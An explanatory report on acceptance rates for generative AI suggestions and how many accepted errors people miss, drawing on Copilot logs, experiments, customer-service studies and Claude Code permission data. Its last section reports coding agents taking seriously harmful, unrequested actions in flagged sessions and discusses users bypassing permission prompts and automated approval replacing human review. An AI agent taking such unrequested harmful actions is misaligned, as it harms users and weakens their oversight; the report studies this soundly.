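# How often knowledge workers accept generative AI suggestions, and how many accepted errors they miss

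## What an acceptance rate measures

Generative AI produces text, program code and computer commands, which professionals usually receive as suggestions and decide whether to use. A programmer may see a predicted line of code in grey ahead of the cursor, or a lawyer may ask for a draft of a brief. The most common measure of these decisions is the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that people accept.

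Published figures on acceptance seem hard to reconcile. Programmers accepted about 30% of the code GitHub Copilot proposed as they typed, according to Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023) in *Sea Change in Software Development*. Users of Claude Code, an agent that carries out programming tasks, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found that people who consulted a chatbot on reasoning problems followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

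These figures have different denominators. The 30% is a share of all the suggestions Copilot showed, whether or not they were correct or wanted. The 97% is a share of permission requests, most of them probably harmless. The 80% is a share of wrong answers, counted only when people had asked for an answer. One person could produce all three figures while working with the same care throughout.

### Terms

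A generative AI suggestion is any text, code or action that a generative model proposes and that a person can use or reject. Acceptance means choosing to use it, whether by pressing a key, clicking "approve" or pasting a paragraph into a report. An edit is a change the person makes to accepted output. Retention is how much accepted output remains unchanged in the finished work. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity* approximated retention by checking accepted code after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. It counted code as "mostly unchanged" if character-level edits had altered less than a third of it.

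An override is a decision to reject or change what the system recommended, though usage varies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists overriding and modifying an output as separate interventions.

An acceptance rate depends heavily on how researchers count suggestions that users accept and then edit. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, logged 55 students in a first-year programming course using a code-completion tool on one exercise. The average student accepted 18.4 suggestions unchanged, accepted and immediately modified 17.7, accepted and immediately deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. Hutchison and colleagues class the modified suggestions as rejected, which on these averages gives an acceptance rate of about 25%. Counting every suggestion accepted with the tab key, including those then modified or deleted, would give about 50%.

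Even when programmers accept a suggestion and leave it unedited, they may not have judged it correct. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked 21 programmers to watch recordings of their own sessions with Copilot and label what they had been doing at each moment. One label, "deferring thought for later", meant accepting a suggestion with a plan to check it afterwards. Copilot showed its suggestions in a single colour, so a programmer might accept one just to read it with the usual colour coding, or accept several lines in a row and judge them together. A flawed suggestion can also be useful. GitHub's researchers concluded that a useful template to tinker with may be as good as a perfectly correct but obvious line.

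The basic measure of accepted errors is the follow rate on wrong suggestions, the share of incorrect AI suggestions that a person accepts. The miss rate is the share of errors in AI output that the person checking it fails to catch. The two rates are equal when every suggestion is either right or wrong and the person can only accept or refuse it. They can differ in longer work. A lawyer who accepts a draft with four invented citations and strikes out three of them has followed a wrong suggestion but has a miss rate of 25%. Discrimination is a person's acceptance rate for correct suggestions minus their acceptance rate for wrong ones.

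Measuring any of these requires knowing which suggestions are wrong, so researchers often insert a mistake, called a planted error, into AI output to see whether people catch it. In an example from Hutchison and colleagues, a student needs a counter to go up but sees a line of code that makes it go down.

Overreliance means accepting AI output that the person would have done better to reject or check. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behavior from trust, which is an attitude. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Other causes include fatigue, as when a tired reviewer never looks at the evidence, and inexperience, as when a novice could not have spotted the flaw but could have asked someone.

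### What counts as one suggestion

At the business-data company ZoomInfo, programmers accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of the lines it suggested, according to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025). If both rates describe the same pool of suggestions, the accepted ones were on average about half as long as the refused ones. The share of suggestions accepted shows how often the tool was of some use, while the share of lines is closer to how much of its output went into the code. The rate also depends on whether copied code counts as accepted. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), on a company's own coding assistant, gives an acceptance rate of 38%, which rises to 48.3% when code that developers copied is included.

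Suggestions also come in larger units, such as a drafted email, an action like deleting a folder, or a whole deliverable like a finished report. Larger units are more likely to contain a mistake. Suppose each line of code independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. A 20-line suggestion then has an 18% chance of containing at least one wrong line, and a 100-line suggestion has a 63% chance. A follow rate per document therefore measures a different lapse from a follow rate per line, and the two are not directly comparable.

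Accepting long text is harder to treat as a single decision. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the standard measures were developed for systems that output one label, which a person could adopt or not. Someone working with a language model may adopt a draft's structure while distrusting its facts, or exchange ten turns with the model until nobody can say whose idea a sentence was. The researchers suggest measuring how far the final text differs from the AI's draft, by sentence and by paragraph. That would describe how much people take over, but a heavily edited draft can still contain the AI's one serious error.

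The denominator of the acceptance rate also depends on the software. Copilot's designers set rules for when to request a completion and when to abandon it, and only completions shown on screen count toward the rate. A vendor can raise the rate by withholding weak suggestions, even if users judge suggestions the same way as before.

### Optional suggestions and approval requests

Ignoring a code completion takes almost no effort. Mozannar and colleagues explain that Copilot's log recorded a rejection whenever the programmer pressed the escape key or kept typing something different. A "rejected" suggestion may therefore have been wrong, or correct but unread.

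A permission prompt is a coding agent's request for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Work stops until the user answers. Anthropic's *Security* documentation for Claude Code says that the agent can read files by default but needs explicit permission to edit them or run commands, and that users can approve an action once or allow such actions automatically. Approving takes a click, but refusing stalls the task or forces the agent to take another route. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. When users allow some kinds of command automatically, those commands no longer produce prompts, so the acceptance rate covers only the prompts that still appear.

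Completions and permission requests would have different acceptance rates even if programmers handled both with equal care and skill. Programmers leave optional completions unused for many reasons besides errors, which keeps that rate low. Most permission requests are routine, and approving them lets programmers get back to work. So the 30% rate for completions does not show that programmers are choosy, and the 97% rate for permissions does not by itself show that they are careless.

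Tracking the acceptance rate can also distort it. In LeadDev's *The Rise – and Looming Fall – of Acceptance Rate* (2025), Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog warns that developers whose managers watch the rate may accept more suggestions just to look productive.

### The arithmetic

Let e be the share of suggestions that are wrong. Let a be the share of correct suggestions that a person accepts, and b the share of wrong ones, which is the follow rate on wrong suggestions. The overall acceptance rate A is then

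A = (1 − e)a + eb

and the share of accepted suggestions that are wrong is eb/A. Discrimination is a − b.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 10% are wrong. A perfect checker (a = 1, b = 0) accepts the 900 correct suggestions and rejects the 100 wrong ones. An indiscriminate checker, who accepts 90% of suggestions regardless of quality (a = b = 0.9), accepts 810 correct suggestions and 90 wrong ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, but 10% of what the indiscriminate checker accepts is wrong, the same error rate as if nobody had checked. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns more generally that adding a human to automated decisions "does not inherently ensure better outcomes".

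An acceptance rate alone therefore cannot separate good checking from none. Combined with an estimate of e, it can set a limit. Since a cannot exceed 1, A can be at most (1 − e) + eb, and rearranging gives

b ≥ (A − (1 − e))/e

If a person accepts more suggestions than there are correct ones, the extra acceptances must be of wrong suggestions. Suppose users approve 970 of 1,000 permission requests. If 30 requests were bad, all 970 approvals could have gone to good ones, so the record is compatible with perfect checking. If 100 were bad, only 900 were good, so users must have approved at least 70 of the 100 bad requests.

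| Acceptance rate | 3% wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0% | 40% | 70% | 85% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Lowest follow rate on wrong suggestions compatible with each acceptance rate.*

A zero in the table means that the acceptance rate alone can't show whether users accepted any errors, so it is no reason for reassurance. If 3% of requests are bad, a user could reach a 97% approval rate by refusing only the bad ones, or by approving all of them and refusing a few good ones. The error share for Claude Code is unknown; Anthropic says only that most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands. For code completions, with a 30% acceptance rate, the bound stays at zero unless more than 70% of suggestions are wrong.

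The follow rate and the share of accepted work that is wrong can also move in opposite directions. Suppose two people accept every correct suggestion. One uses a tool that is wrong 10% of the time and follows 30% of its errors, so 3.2% of what she accepts is wrong. The other uses a tool that is wrong 2% of the time and follows 90% of its errors, so 1.8% of what he accepts is wrong. His work contains fewer errors because his tool makes fewer, even though he is much worse at catching them. An employer may care mostly about the errors in delivered work, but the follow rate is a better guide to what will happen when the tool fails badly.

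Psychologists describe the same problem with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people supervising AI. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, set out the formulas for tests in which candidates check AI drafts. A hit is a corrected error, so the hit rate H is 1 − b if every acceptance lets the error through. A false alarm is a needless change to something true, so the false-alarm rate FA is 1 − a. Sensitivity is

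d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The indiscriminate checker objects to 10% of wrong suggestions and 10% of correct ones, and has a sensitivity of zero.

A low hit rate may reflect a weak ability to spot errors or just a reluctance to object. Someone who catches 50% of errors and needlessly changes 2% of correct statements has a sensitivity of 2.05, while someone who catches 85% and changes 15% has a sensitivity of 2.07. The two are about equally able to tell right from wrong, but the first misses more than three times as many errors. A test that scores only the errors caught rewards people for suspecting everything, so Peh and colleagues want tests to include true but surprising statements alongside the planted errors.

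How ready people ought to be to object depends on the odds and the stakes. In the formula that Peh and colleagues use, a checker should object when the evidence in view is more than β* times as likely for a wrong statement as for a true one, with

β* = [Pr(true)/Pr(error)] × [(V_CR + C_FA)/(V_H + C_M)]

The V terms are the values of leaving a true statement alone (V_CR) and of catching an error (V_H), and the C terms are the costs of a needless change (C_FA) and of a missed error (C_M). If the value and cost terms balance, the threshold is 9 when 10% of statements are wrong and 99 when 1% are. It is therefore reasonable to accept suggestions more readily from a more reliable tool, up to the point where a missed error does serious harm. Peh and colleagues define overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. This report's use of the word is closer to that definition than to a count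 of wrong suggestions followed.

### What each kind of study can observe

Usage records come from real work, often at very large scale, and they give A. They rarely give e, because nobody has marked which suggestions were wrong. Retention measures help only in part, since they register a bad line if a programmer deletes it within ten minutes but count it as retained if nobody notices it.

Unlike usage records, experiments let researchers decide which suggestions are wrong. This fixes e, and the researchers can then observe a and b directly. Many experiments also ask participants for their own answer before showing the AI's, since a person who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term "correct self-reliance" for starting with the right answer and keeping it after seeing wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From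 Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this two-step design in 20 of them. The design lets researchers calculate a "switch fraction", the share of initial answers that people change after seeing the AI's. A separate "agreement fraction" is the share of decisions that match the AI's advice. Neither fraction shows whether the advice was right, so both can be high among people who rely on the AI badly.

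This design makes the experiments less like ordinary work. Code completion has no such first step, because the suggestion appears before the programmer has written the line. In 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were novices, and in 7 the researchers simulated the AI. The error share is also artificial, because Shaw and Nave made roughly half of their chatbot's answers wrong. By the threshold formula, people who notice that a tool fails half the time should object far more readily than people whose tool fails once in fifty, so a follow rate from the laboratory may not carry over to the office, where it could be higher or lower.

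Case records, such as court decisions and incident databases, contain only errors that somebody caught. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that incidents involving overreliance had increased as AI use spread. Wider use would produce such a rise even if people checked as well as before. Nobody knows how many sound drafts people sent out in the same period, or how many errors remain undetected in filed documents, so these records can't be used to estimate A or b. They do show that serious errors get past people whose job was to stop them.

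Surveys rely on self-report, which Peh and colleagues note measures what people believe about their skill, not the skill itself. Raees and Papangelis make a similar point about trust, which people can express in a system simply because it agrees with them. A respondent's statement that she always checks AI output doesn't give a value for b. But it may be the only evidence of checking done outside the tool, such as calling a colleague or reading the original document, because usage logs don't record it.

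## Usage records of optional suggestions: code completion, customer support and patient messages

A code completion tool predicts what a programmer is about to type. When the programmer pauses, GitHub Copilot sends part of the existing code to a language model and shows the model's continuation in grey at the cursor. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing tab, which inserts it into the file. The software logs every suggestion it shows and every one the programmer accepts.

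*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) matched four weeks of Copilot usage logs with survey answers from 2,047 people who were trying the tool before its general release. The average participant reached about 13,100 points where the software's rules allowed a suggestion. Copilot showed one at about one in seven of these points, or 1,872 times, and the participant accepted 504 (27%). An earlier completion tool, IntelliCode Compose, had an acceptance rate of 10%, which the researchers attributed to the kinds of completion it offered or perhaps to its interface.

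### What happens to accepted code

When GitHub checked accepted suggestions after ten minutes, fewer than half were completely unchanged, but about three-quarters were "mostly unchanged", meaning users had changed less than a third of the text.

| Time since acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

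*Share of accepted suggestions still in the file, averaged over users, in GitHub's 2022 data.*

Programmers accepted 27 of every 100 suggestions shown. They altered or removed 36% of the accepted suggestions within half a minute, and only another 18% over the next nine and a half minutes. After ten minutes, about 20 of the 27 were still recognizable, including about 13 that were unchanged.

These figures measure how much of Copilot's text people kept, which is only loosely related to how many of its mistakes they caught. A programmer can fix a serious bug by correcting one reversed comparison sign, and the suggestion still counts as mostly unchanged. Deleting a correct function because the plan changed lowers the survival rate, even though the programmer found no error.

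Ziegler and colleagues found that, of their measures, acceptance rate best matched programmers' own sense of being productive. The correlation was 0.24, which explains about 6% of the variation between people. The share of accepted code that survived ten minutes unchanged had a correlation of zero. In the later journal version, *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, the link with acceptance held at every level of experience, though it was weaker for people with no professional experience (0.14) than for those with six to ten years (0.27).

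The researchers warned against reading too much into this correlation. They wrote that a developer whose faulty tab key accidentally accepted 80% of suggestions would be no more productive, and that a vendor could raise the acceptance rate by splitting each suggestion in half and showing the halves in turn. The correlation also relies on how productive people felt, and a later experiment by the research organization METR, described below, found that programmers can be badly wrong about that.

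Acceptance also varied with working time and programming language. American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. The hour itself mattered little, but people accepted a smaller share of suggestions when they coded outside their usual times, as when someone who normally worked on weekdays coded on a rare Saturday. Among the three most common programming languages, JavaScript and Python had higher acceptance rates than TypeScript.

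### Rates in later deployments

Dohmke and colleagues reported that 934,533 Copilot users accepted about 30% of suggestions on average, and the rate rose over time. According to ITPro's news report on the analysis, *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted*, users accepted 28.9% of suggestions in their first three months and 32.1% in the next three, and the rate neared 34% in the sixth month.

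Dohmke and colleagues attribute the rise to developers learning to use the tool and trusting it more, but it could have other causes. GitHub's researchers note in the journal article that acceptance typically goes up when the company improves the model or the way the software builds its prompts. People who disliked Copilot may also have stopped using it, leaving users more willing to accept suggestions in the later months. Any of these could raise the acceptance rate without users getting better or worse at spotting mistakes.

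The same analysis ranked developers by their GitHub activity before they started using Copilot. The least active fifth accepted 31.9% of suggestions and the most active fifth 26.2%, a gap of 5.7 percentage points. If activity is a fair stand-in for experience, experienced programmers are somewhat choosier.

*Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) covers one company, where more than 400 developers had access to Copilot. Over 26 days in late 2024, Copilot made about 6,500 suggestions a day there. Developers accepted 33% of suggestions and 20% of suggested lines, which added about 75,000 lines to the company's code. A partial acceptance counts in full, so a programmer who takes only the first few words of a ten-line suggestion is counted as having accepted it.

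Acceptance rates at ZoomInfo ranged from about 14% to 32% depending on the language. They were around 30% for TypeScript, Java, Python and JavaScript, and lower for HTML, CSS, JSON and SQL, which describe web pages, data and database queries. Bakal and colleagues say they don't know why these were lower, or why their overall rates were close to those reported by GitHub and by other companies with different tools, including Google.

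The agreement is only partial, because some tools have had acceptance rates well outside that range. At the company described in *Intuition to Evidence*, acceptance of code from an in-house assistant rose from 4.7% to 38% in six months, while the volume of generated code grew a thousandfold. A completion tool at a Russian research center had an acceptance rate of 18.4% until its designers changed the timing of its suggestions.

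Some large companies instead publish the share of their new code that AI generates. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at 75% in 2026, up from just over a quarter in late 2024, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI. Pichai said engineers approve this code. Microsoft's figure in April 2025 was 20–30% for some projects.

The share of code that AI produces does not measure how selective engineers are. Suppose a tool shows a programmer 10,000 lines and she accepts 2,000. Her acceptance rate by lines is 20%. If she types another 2,000 lines herself, AI has produced half of her code. If she types only 667, the AI share rises to 75%, but her acceptance rate is still 20%.

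### Careful judgment or cheap refusals

Programmers might leave two-thirds of completions unused because they read them and judge them not good enough, or because most completions appear when programmers don't want one. Several studies have evidence that helps distinguish between these explanations.

Mozannar and colleagues asked programmers to label what they were doing in recordings of their sessions with Copilot. The programmers accepted 34% of 1,024 suggestions, with individual rates between 14% and 61%. They accepted 80% when they were examining the suggestion on the screen, 12% when they were thinking about what to write next, and 7% when they were busy writing new code. The overall rate therefore depended heavily on how often suggestions appeared when programmers were ready to look at them. However, the programmers labeled the sessions afterward, and may have been more inclined to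 remember examining a suggestion if they had accepted it.

Programmers also turned down many suggestions before getting one they wanted. To steer Copilot, they wrote comments describing the code they needed, and suggestions kept appearing while they were still writing. They accepted about 11% of these 234 suggestions, but 81% of their 59 attempts to steer the tool ended with an accepted suggestion.

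In one of these attempts, a participant rejected a wrong suggestion but may then have accepted another. The participant had a correlation matrix, a table of how closely each pair of variables moves together, and wanted to know which two variables were most strongly related. Copilot's first suggestion returned the largest values instead of their positions, and the participant did not accept it. After rewording the comment, the participant accepted a line that finds the position of the largest value in the table. But the largest value in such a table is normally 1, the correlation of each variable with itself. Unless the participant had already removed those entries, the accepted line was wrong too. The log would show one refusal and one acceptance whether or not the accepted line was correct.

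Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, built a filter for a code completion tool at their research center. Before the tool requested a suggestion, the filter used signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances, but not the code itself, to estimate whether the developer was likely to accept one. It blocked 768 of 2,190 requests (about 35%), and developers accepted 34.2% of the suggestions that still appeared, up from 18.4% before the filter was introduced.

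If developers would have ignored all the blocked suggestions, blocking them would by itself have raised the acceptance rate from 18.4% to about 28%. This doesn't explain the remaining six points of the increase. The study compared two periods without randomization, only nine developers used the tool regularly, and their tasks or habits may have changed between the periods. Still, the first ten points or so fit the view that developers refuse many suggestions for reasons that have little to do with the code. In a test on older data, a filter that used only information about what the developer was doing screened out 42% of the refused suggestions and 3.5% of the accepted ones.

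Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, compared accepted and refused suggestions in about 66,000 logged decisions by 113 developers at a large technology company. The most consistent difference was in past behavior. Developers and projects with a record of accepting suggestions accounted for a disproportionate share of the accepted ones. Accepted suggestions also tended to come after longer gaps between suggestions and in projects with less existing code ahead of the cursor. Neither a suggestion's length nor its similarity to the code above it made a significant difference.

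The version of the editing software was another strong predictor of acceptance, and developers accepted more suggestions in older versions. Jiang and colleagues treat the software version as a stand-in for the version of the underlying model, which the company would not disclose. The company says that programming libraries kept changing but the model had been trained on older code, so its suggestions fitted less well over time. If so, developers were responding, at least roughly, to a real decline in quality.

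The researchers used a dozen such features to build a program that predicts whether a developer will accept a suggestion. It was right 92.2% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and refused suggestions. It was right 97.3% of the time on the real mix of suggestions, but a program that always predicted refusal would have been right about 90% of the time there, because the published error rates imply that developers accepted only about 9% or 10% of suggestions.

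None of the dozen features measures whether the suggested code is correct. Developers may still care about correctness, and the features can reflect it indirectly, since a project where the model does well will build up a high acceptance record. But if developers decided most cases by reading each suggestion carefully, a program that doesn't check the code should have had more trouble predicting their decisions.

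Judgment plays some part in whether developers accept a suggestion. One ZoomInfo developer wrote that they use a suggestion if it makes sense, "but that is wrong a lot of the time". But poor timing and irrelevance seem to account for a large share of refusals of unrequested completions.

### Accepting first and checking later

The acceptance rate also overstates approval, because programmers sometimes accept a suggestion and plan to check it later. Participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study labeled 61 such moments. The suggestions they put off checking were about as long as the rest, although the researchers had expected people to postpone checking mainly for long ones.

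Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. When they postponed checking, they began it immediately after accepting the suggestion in 53% of cases. Including this later checking raises the average time spent checking such a suggestion from 3.3 to 15.2 seconds. Programmers also rechecked 19% of the suggestions they had checked before accepting.

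Programmers spent an average of 22.4% of each session checking Copilot's suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. Checking and editing suggestions together took about a third of the session. This is good evidence that programmers don't simply accept suggestions without checking them, although the participants were working on short set tasks and knew that researchers were recording them.

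Time spent checking is not a measure of how many errors were found. In nearly half of the postponed cases, the programmer did not start checking straight away, and the study did not examine lasting consequences such as security flaws. Six of the 21 participants said they were concerned about the quality of their code when using Copilot, and one worried that bugs could "sneak-in and go unnoticed". Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring the share of suggestions that remain in the code after, say, ten minutes, to correct for acceptances that were never meant as approval. However, errors that nobody noticed would also remain.

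### When programmers ask for the code

Irrelevance is a weaker explanation when the programmer has requested the output. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomized trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned with equal probability to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, usually by prompting a chat assistant or an agent.

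The developers studied by Becker and colleagues accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations. Most reported making major changes to clean up the AI's code, and the developers spent 9% of their working time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues list the AI's low reliability among the likely reasons the tools didn't help more. Developers also said the AI lacked their own unwritten knowledge of the project.

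These refusals seem to reflect judgment much more than refusals of grey text do. The developers knew the code well, had usually requested the AI's output, and worked on projects with strict standards. In most of the projects, another developer would also review the finished change. The quality of the submitted work was similar with and without AI, which suggests that developers and reviewers together kept out most of the AI's faults. The trial did not count the errors each group caught.

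The trial's better-known result is that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. This mismatch weakens the main argument for using acceptance as a measure of success, which is that acceptance tracks how productive programmers feel.

These figures are for models from early 2025. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (confidence interval 15% less to 9% more).

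METR considers both estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and some people declined to take part for the same reason. The update concerns speed, so it does not show whether developers now accept more AI output. If the models have improved, a higher acceptance rate would be reasonable and would not by itself suggest that developers check less carefully.

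### Customer support and patient messages

Support agents who chat with customers receive suggested replies or solutions that they can use, adapt or ignore. *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, studies such a tool. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, the study's 2023 version covered 5,179 agents and found that the assistant raised their productivity, improved customers' mood and reduced staff turnover. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most skilled gained little.

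*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that the lowest-performing fifth of agents followed 39% of suggestions, compared with 25% in the next fifth, 22% in the middle fifth and 18% in each of the top two. If each fifth had received the same number of suggestions, the overall rate would have been about 25%, a little below the usual rate for code completion. The gap between the bottom and top fifths is 21 percentage points in these figures and 16 to 17 in the study's regressions.

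The pattern resembles the one among Copilot users, where less active developers accepted more, but it is steeper. It could arise even if strong and weak agents are equally good at recognizing false suggestions, because an agent compares a suggestion with what she would otherwise have written. For a struggling agent, even a mediocre suggestion may be an improvement, so following it is sensible. A very good agent can pass over a correct suggestion because her own reply is better or because she had finished typing before it appeared.

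The gains for less skilled agents in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study fit this account. The agents' better results show that following the tool's suggestions was worthwhile overall, but not what the agents did when the tool was wrong. Average results can improve even as more customers receive confident, incorrect answers.

Software that holds patients' records can draft replies to patients' online messages, and doctors and nurses can start from the draft or from an empty page. As with code completions, an unused draft may have been faulty or just unnecessary, for instance because the clinician preferred to phone the patient. Heavy editing doesn't prove that a clinician checked the draft, since they could rewrite nearly all of it for tone and leave in one piece of dangerous advice. Researchers have therefore also planted errors in drafted replies and counted how many of them the clinicians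 caught.

### Errors among the accepted suggestions

A low acceptance rate can hide poor checking because irrelevant suggestions add to the number of refusals. Suppose a completion tool shows a programmer 1,000 suggestions. She ignores 600 because they have nothing to do with what she is writing. Of the 400 relevant ones, 360 are correct and 40 contain a bug. She can't tell which ones have bugs and accepts three-quarters of each kind, or 270 correct suggestions and 30 with bugs. Her acceptance rate is 30%, the same as the Copilot average, and one in ten of the suggestions she accepts has a bug.

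A second programmer, shown the same 1,000 suggestions, accepts 300 of the 360 correct ones and none of those with bugs. Her acceptance rate is also 30%. If the tool's designers add a filter that removes the 600 irrelevant suggestions, both women's rates rise to 75%, although neither has become more or less careful.

Irrelevant suggestions can also distort the follow rate on wrong suggestions. The first programmer accepted 30 of the 40 relevant suggestions that had bugs, a follow rate of 75%. An analyst who also counted all 600 irrelevant suggestions as wrong would get a rate of under 5% (30 of 640). That lower rate would mostly measure her ability to ignore useless text rather than her vigilance. To learn whether people catch errors, researchers have to look at suggestions that are both tempting and wrong.

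Records from later stages of the work offer some indirect evidence. By May 2026 the analytics company Faros AI had data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. *Vibe Coding* reports that individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request (a proposed change that colleagues review before it becomes part of the software) had all grown several times faster than those gains.

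Bugs per developer could have risen because each developer now produces more code. The rise in incidents per pull request is harder to dismiss, though it could also occur if each pull request now contains more code. The figures also combine accepted completions with code that agents wrote on their own, so they can't show which kind of code the accepted errors came from.

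## Usage records of coding agents: permissions, plans and pull requests

A coding agent carries out instructions given in ordinary language, such as "fix the login bug". It reads files, edits code, runs commands and tests, and uses the results to choose its next action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, reports an average of about ten actions per instruction.

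A person can reject a coding agent's work at three points. Before the work starts, the agent may present a plan, a written outline of the steps it will take. During the work, it may show permission prompts for individual actions. At the end, it often submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change that project members can read line by line and comment on. They either merge it into the project's shared code or close it without merging. Changes written by people also go through pull requests, so researchers can compare them with the agents' changes.

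### Plans and permission prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. The company did not publish the number of prompts behind either figure. Refusals may have fallen because the agent made fewer bad requests or because users became less attentive. The mix of users may also have changed, because from March onward people who disliked prompts could hand approvals to an automated check.

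Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, a much higher share than for permission prompts, and takes the contrast as a sign that people scrutinize plans but click through prompts by reflex. There are other reasons to expect a gap. People made about 70% of the planning decisions in the 400,000 sessions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, so a plan deals with the part they care about most. Rejecting a plan also takes little effort, since there is no work to undo, and a plan can be technically sound but not what the user wanted.

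A plan also covers many actions at once, so some of the gap could come from the size of what users are judging. If users refused 3% of prompts at random, they would refuse at least one in a run of 16 about 39% of the time, though real refusals are probably not random.

A 97% approval rate proves that users approved some bad permission requests only if more than 3% of requests were bad. For plans, the threshold is 39%. The share of bad permission requests is unknown, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough sense of scale. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models, Claude classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If bad permission requests were equally rare, users could have refused every one and still approved 97% of all requests.

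However, irreversible actions are an imperfect proxy for bad ones, because users want many irreversible actions and reversible ones can still do damage. Risky actions are also probably more common among permission prompts than among all actions, because Claude Code doesn't need permission to read files. The approval rate therefore doesn't measure how many bad requests users approve.

Anthropic has more direct evidence of poor checking, including a test in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one dangerous command. It also reviewed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. It reports that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, as did 2.4% of those with automated approval.

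The review of flagged sessions suggests that some users let harmful actions through. It does not show what share of harmful requests users approved, because flagged sessions are not typical and the review did not count refused requests. Some of the harmful actions may also have gone ahead under a standing rule, without a permission prompt.

### Users who turned off the prompts

Users who tire of permission prompts can write a rule that approves a type of command in advance, or switch to a bypass mode that removes all prompts. Anthropic published figures on both for June 2026.

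| Way of avoiding prompts | Share |
|---|---|
| Had written a standing rule for shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

*Standing permissions and bypass use in Claude Code, June 2026. Shell commands are typed instructions that operate the computer directly.*

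Many of the standing rules were very broad. Five percent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely, which the company considers essentially equivalent. If both figures are shares of all active command-line users, nearly everyone with a rule had one that allowed almost any command. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

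The 97% covers only actions that still produced a prompt, so users allowed a larger share of the agent's actions overall. In a quarter of sessions, they saw no prompts unless they turned them back on partway through.

Standing rules can lower the measured approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and the user approves 95 of them, including 60 requests to run the project's tests. She then writes a rule that always allows tests. For the same work, the agent now asks 40 times and she approves 35, so her approval rate drops from 95% to 88%, although she has allowed the same actions.

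On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automated approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Software now reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, who can still choose manual approval. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first. In October the company announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Approval rates after the switch will mostly describe people who chose to keep the prompts, so they won't be comparable with the 97%.

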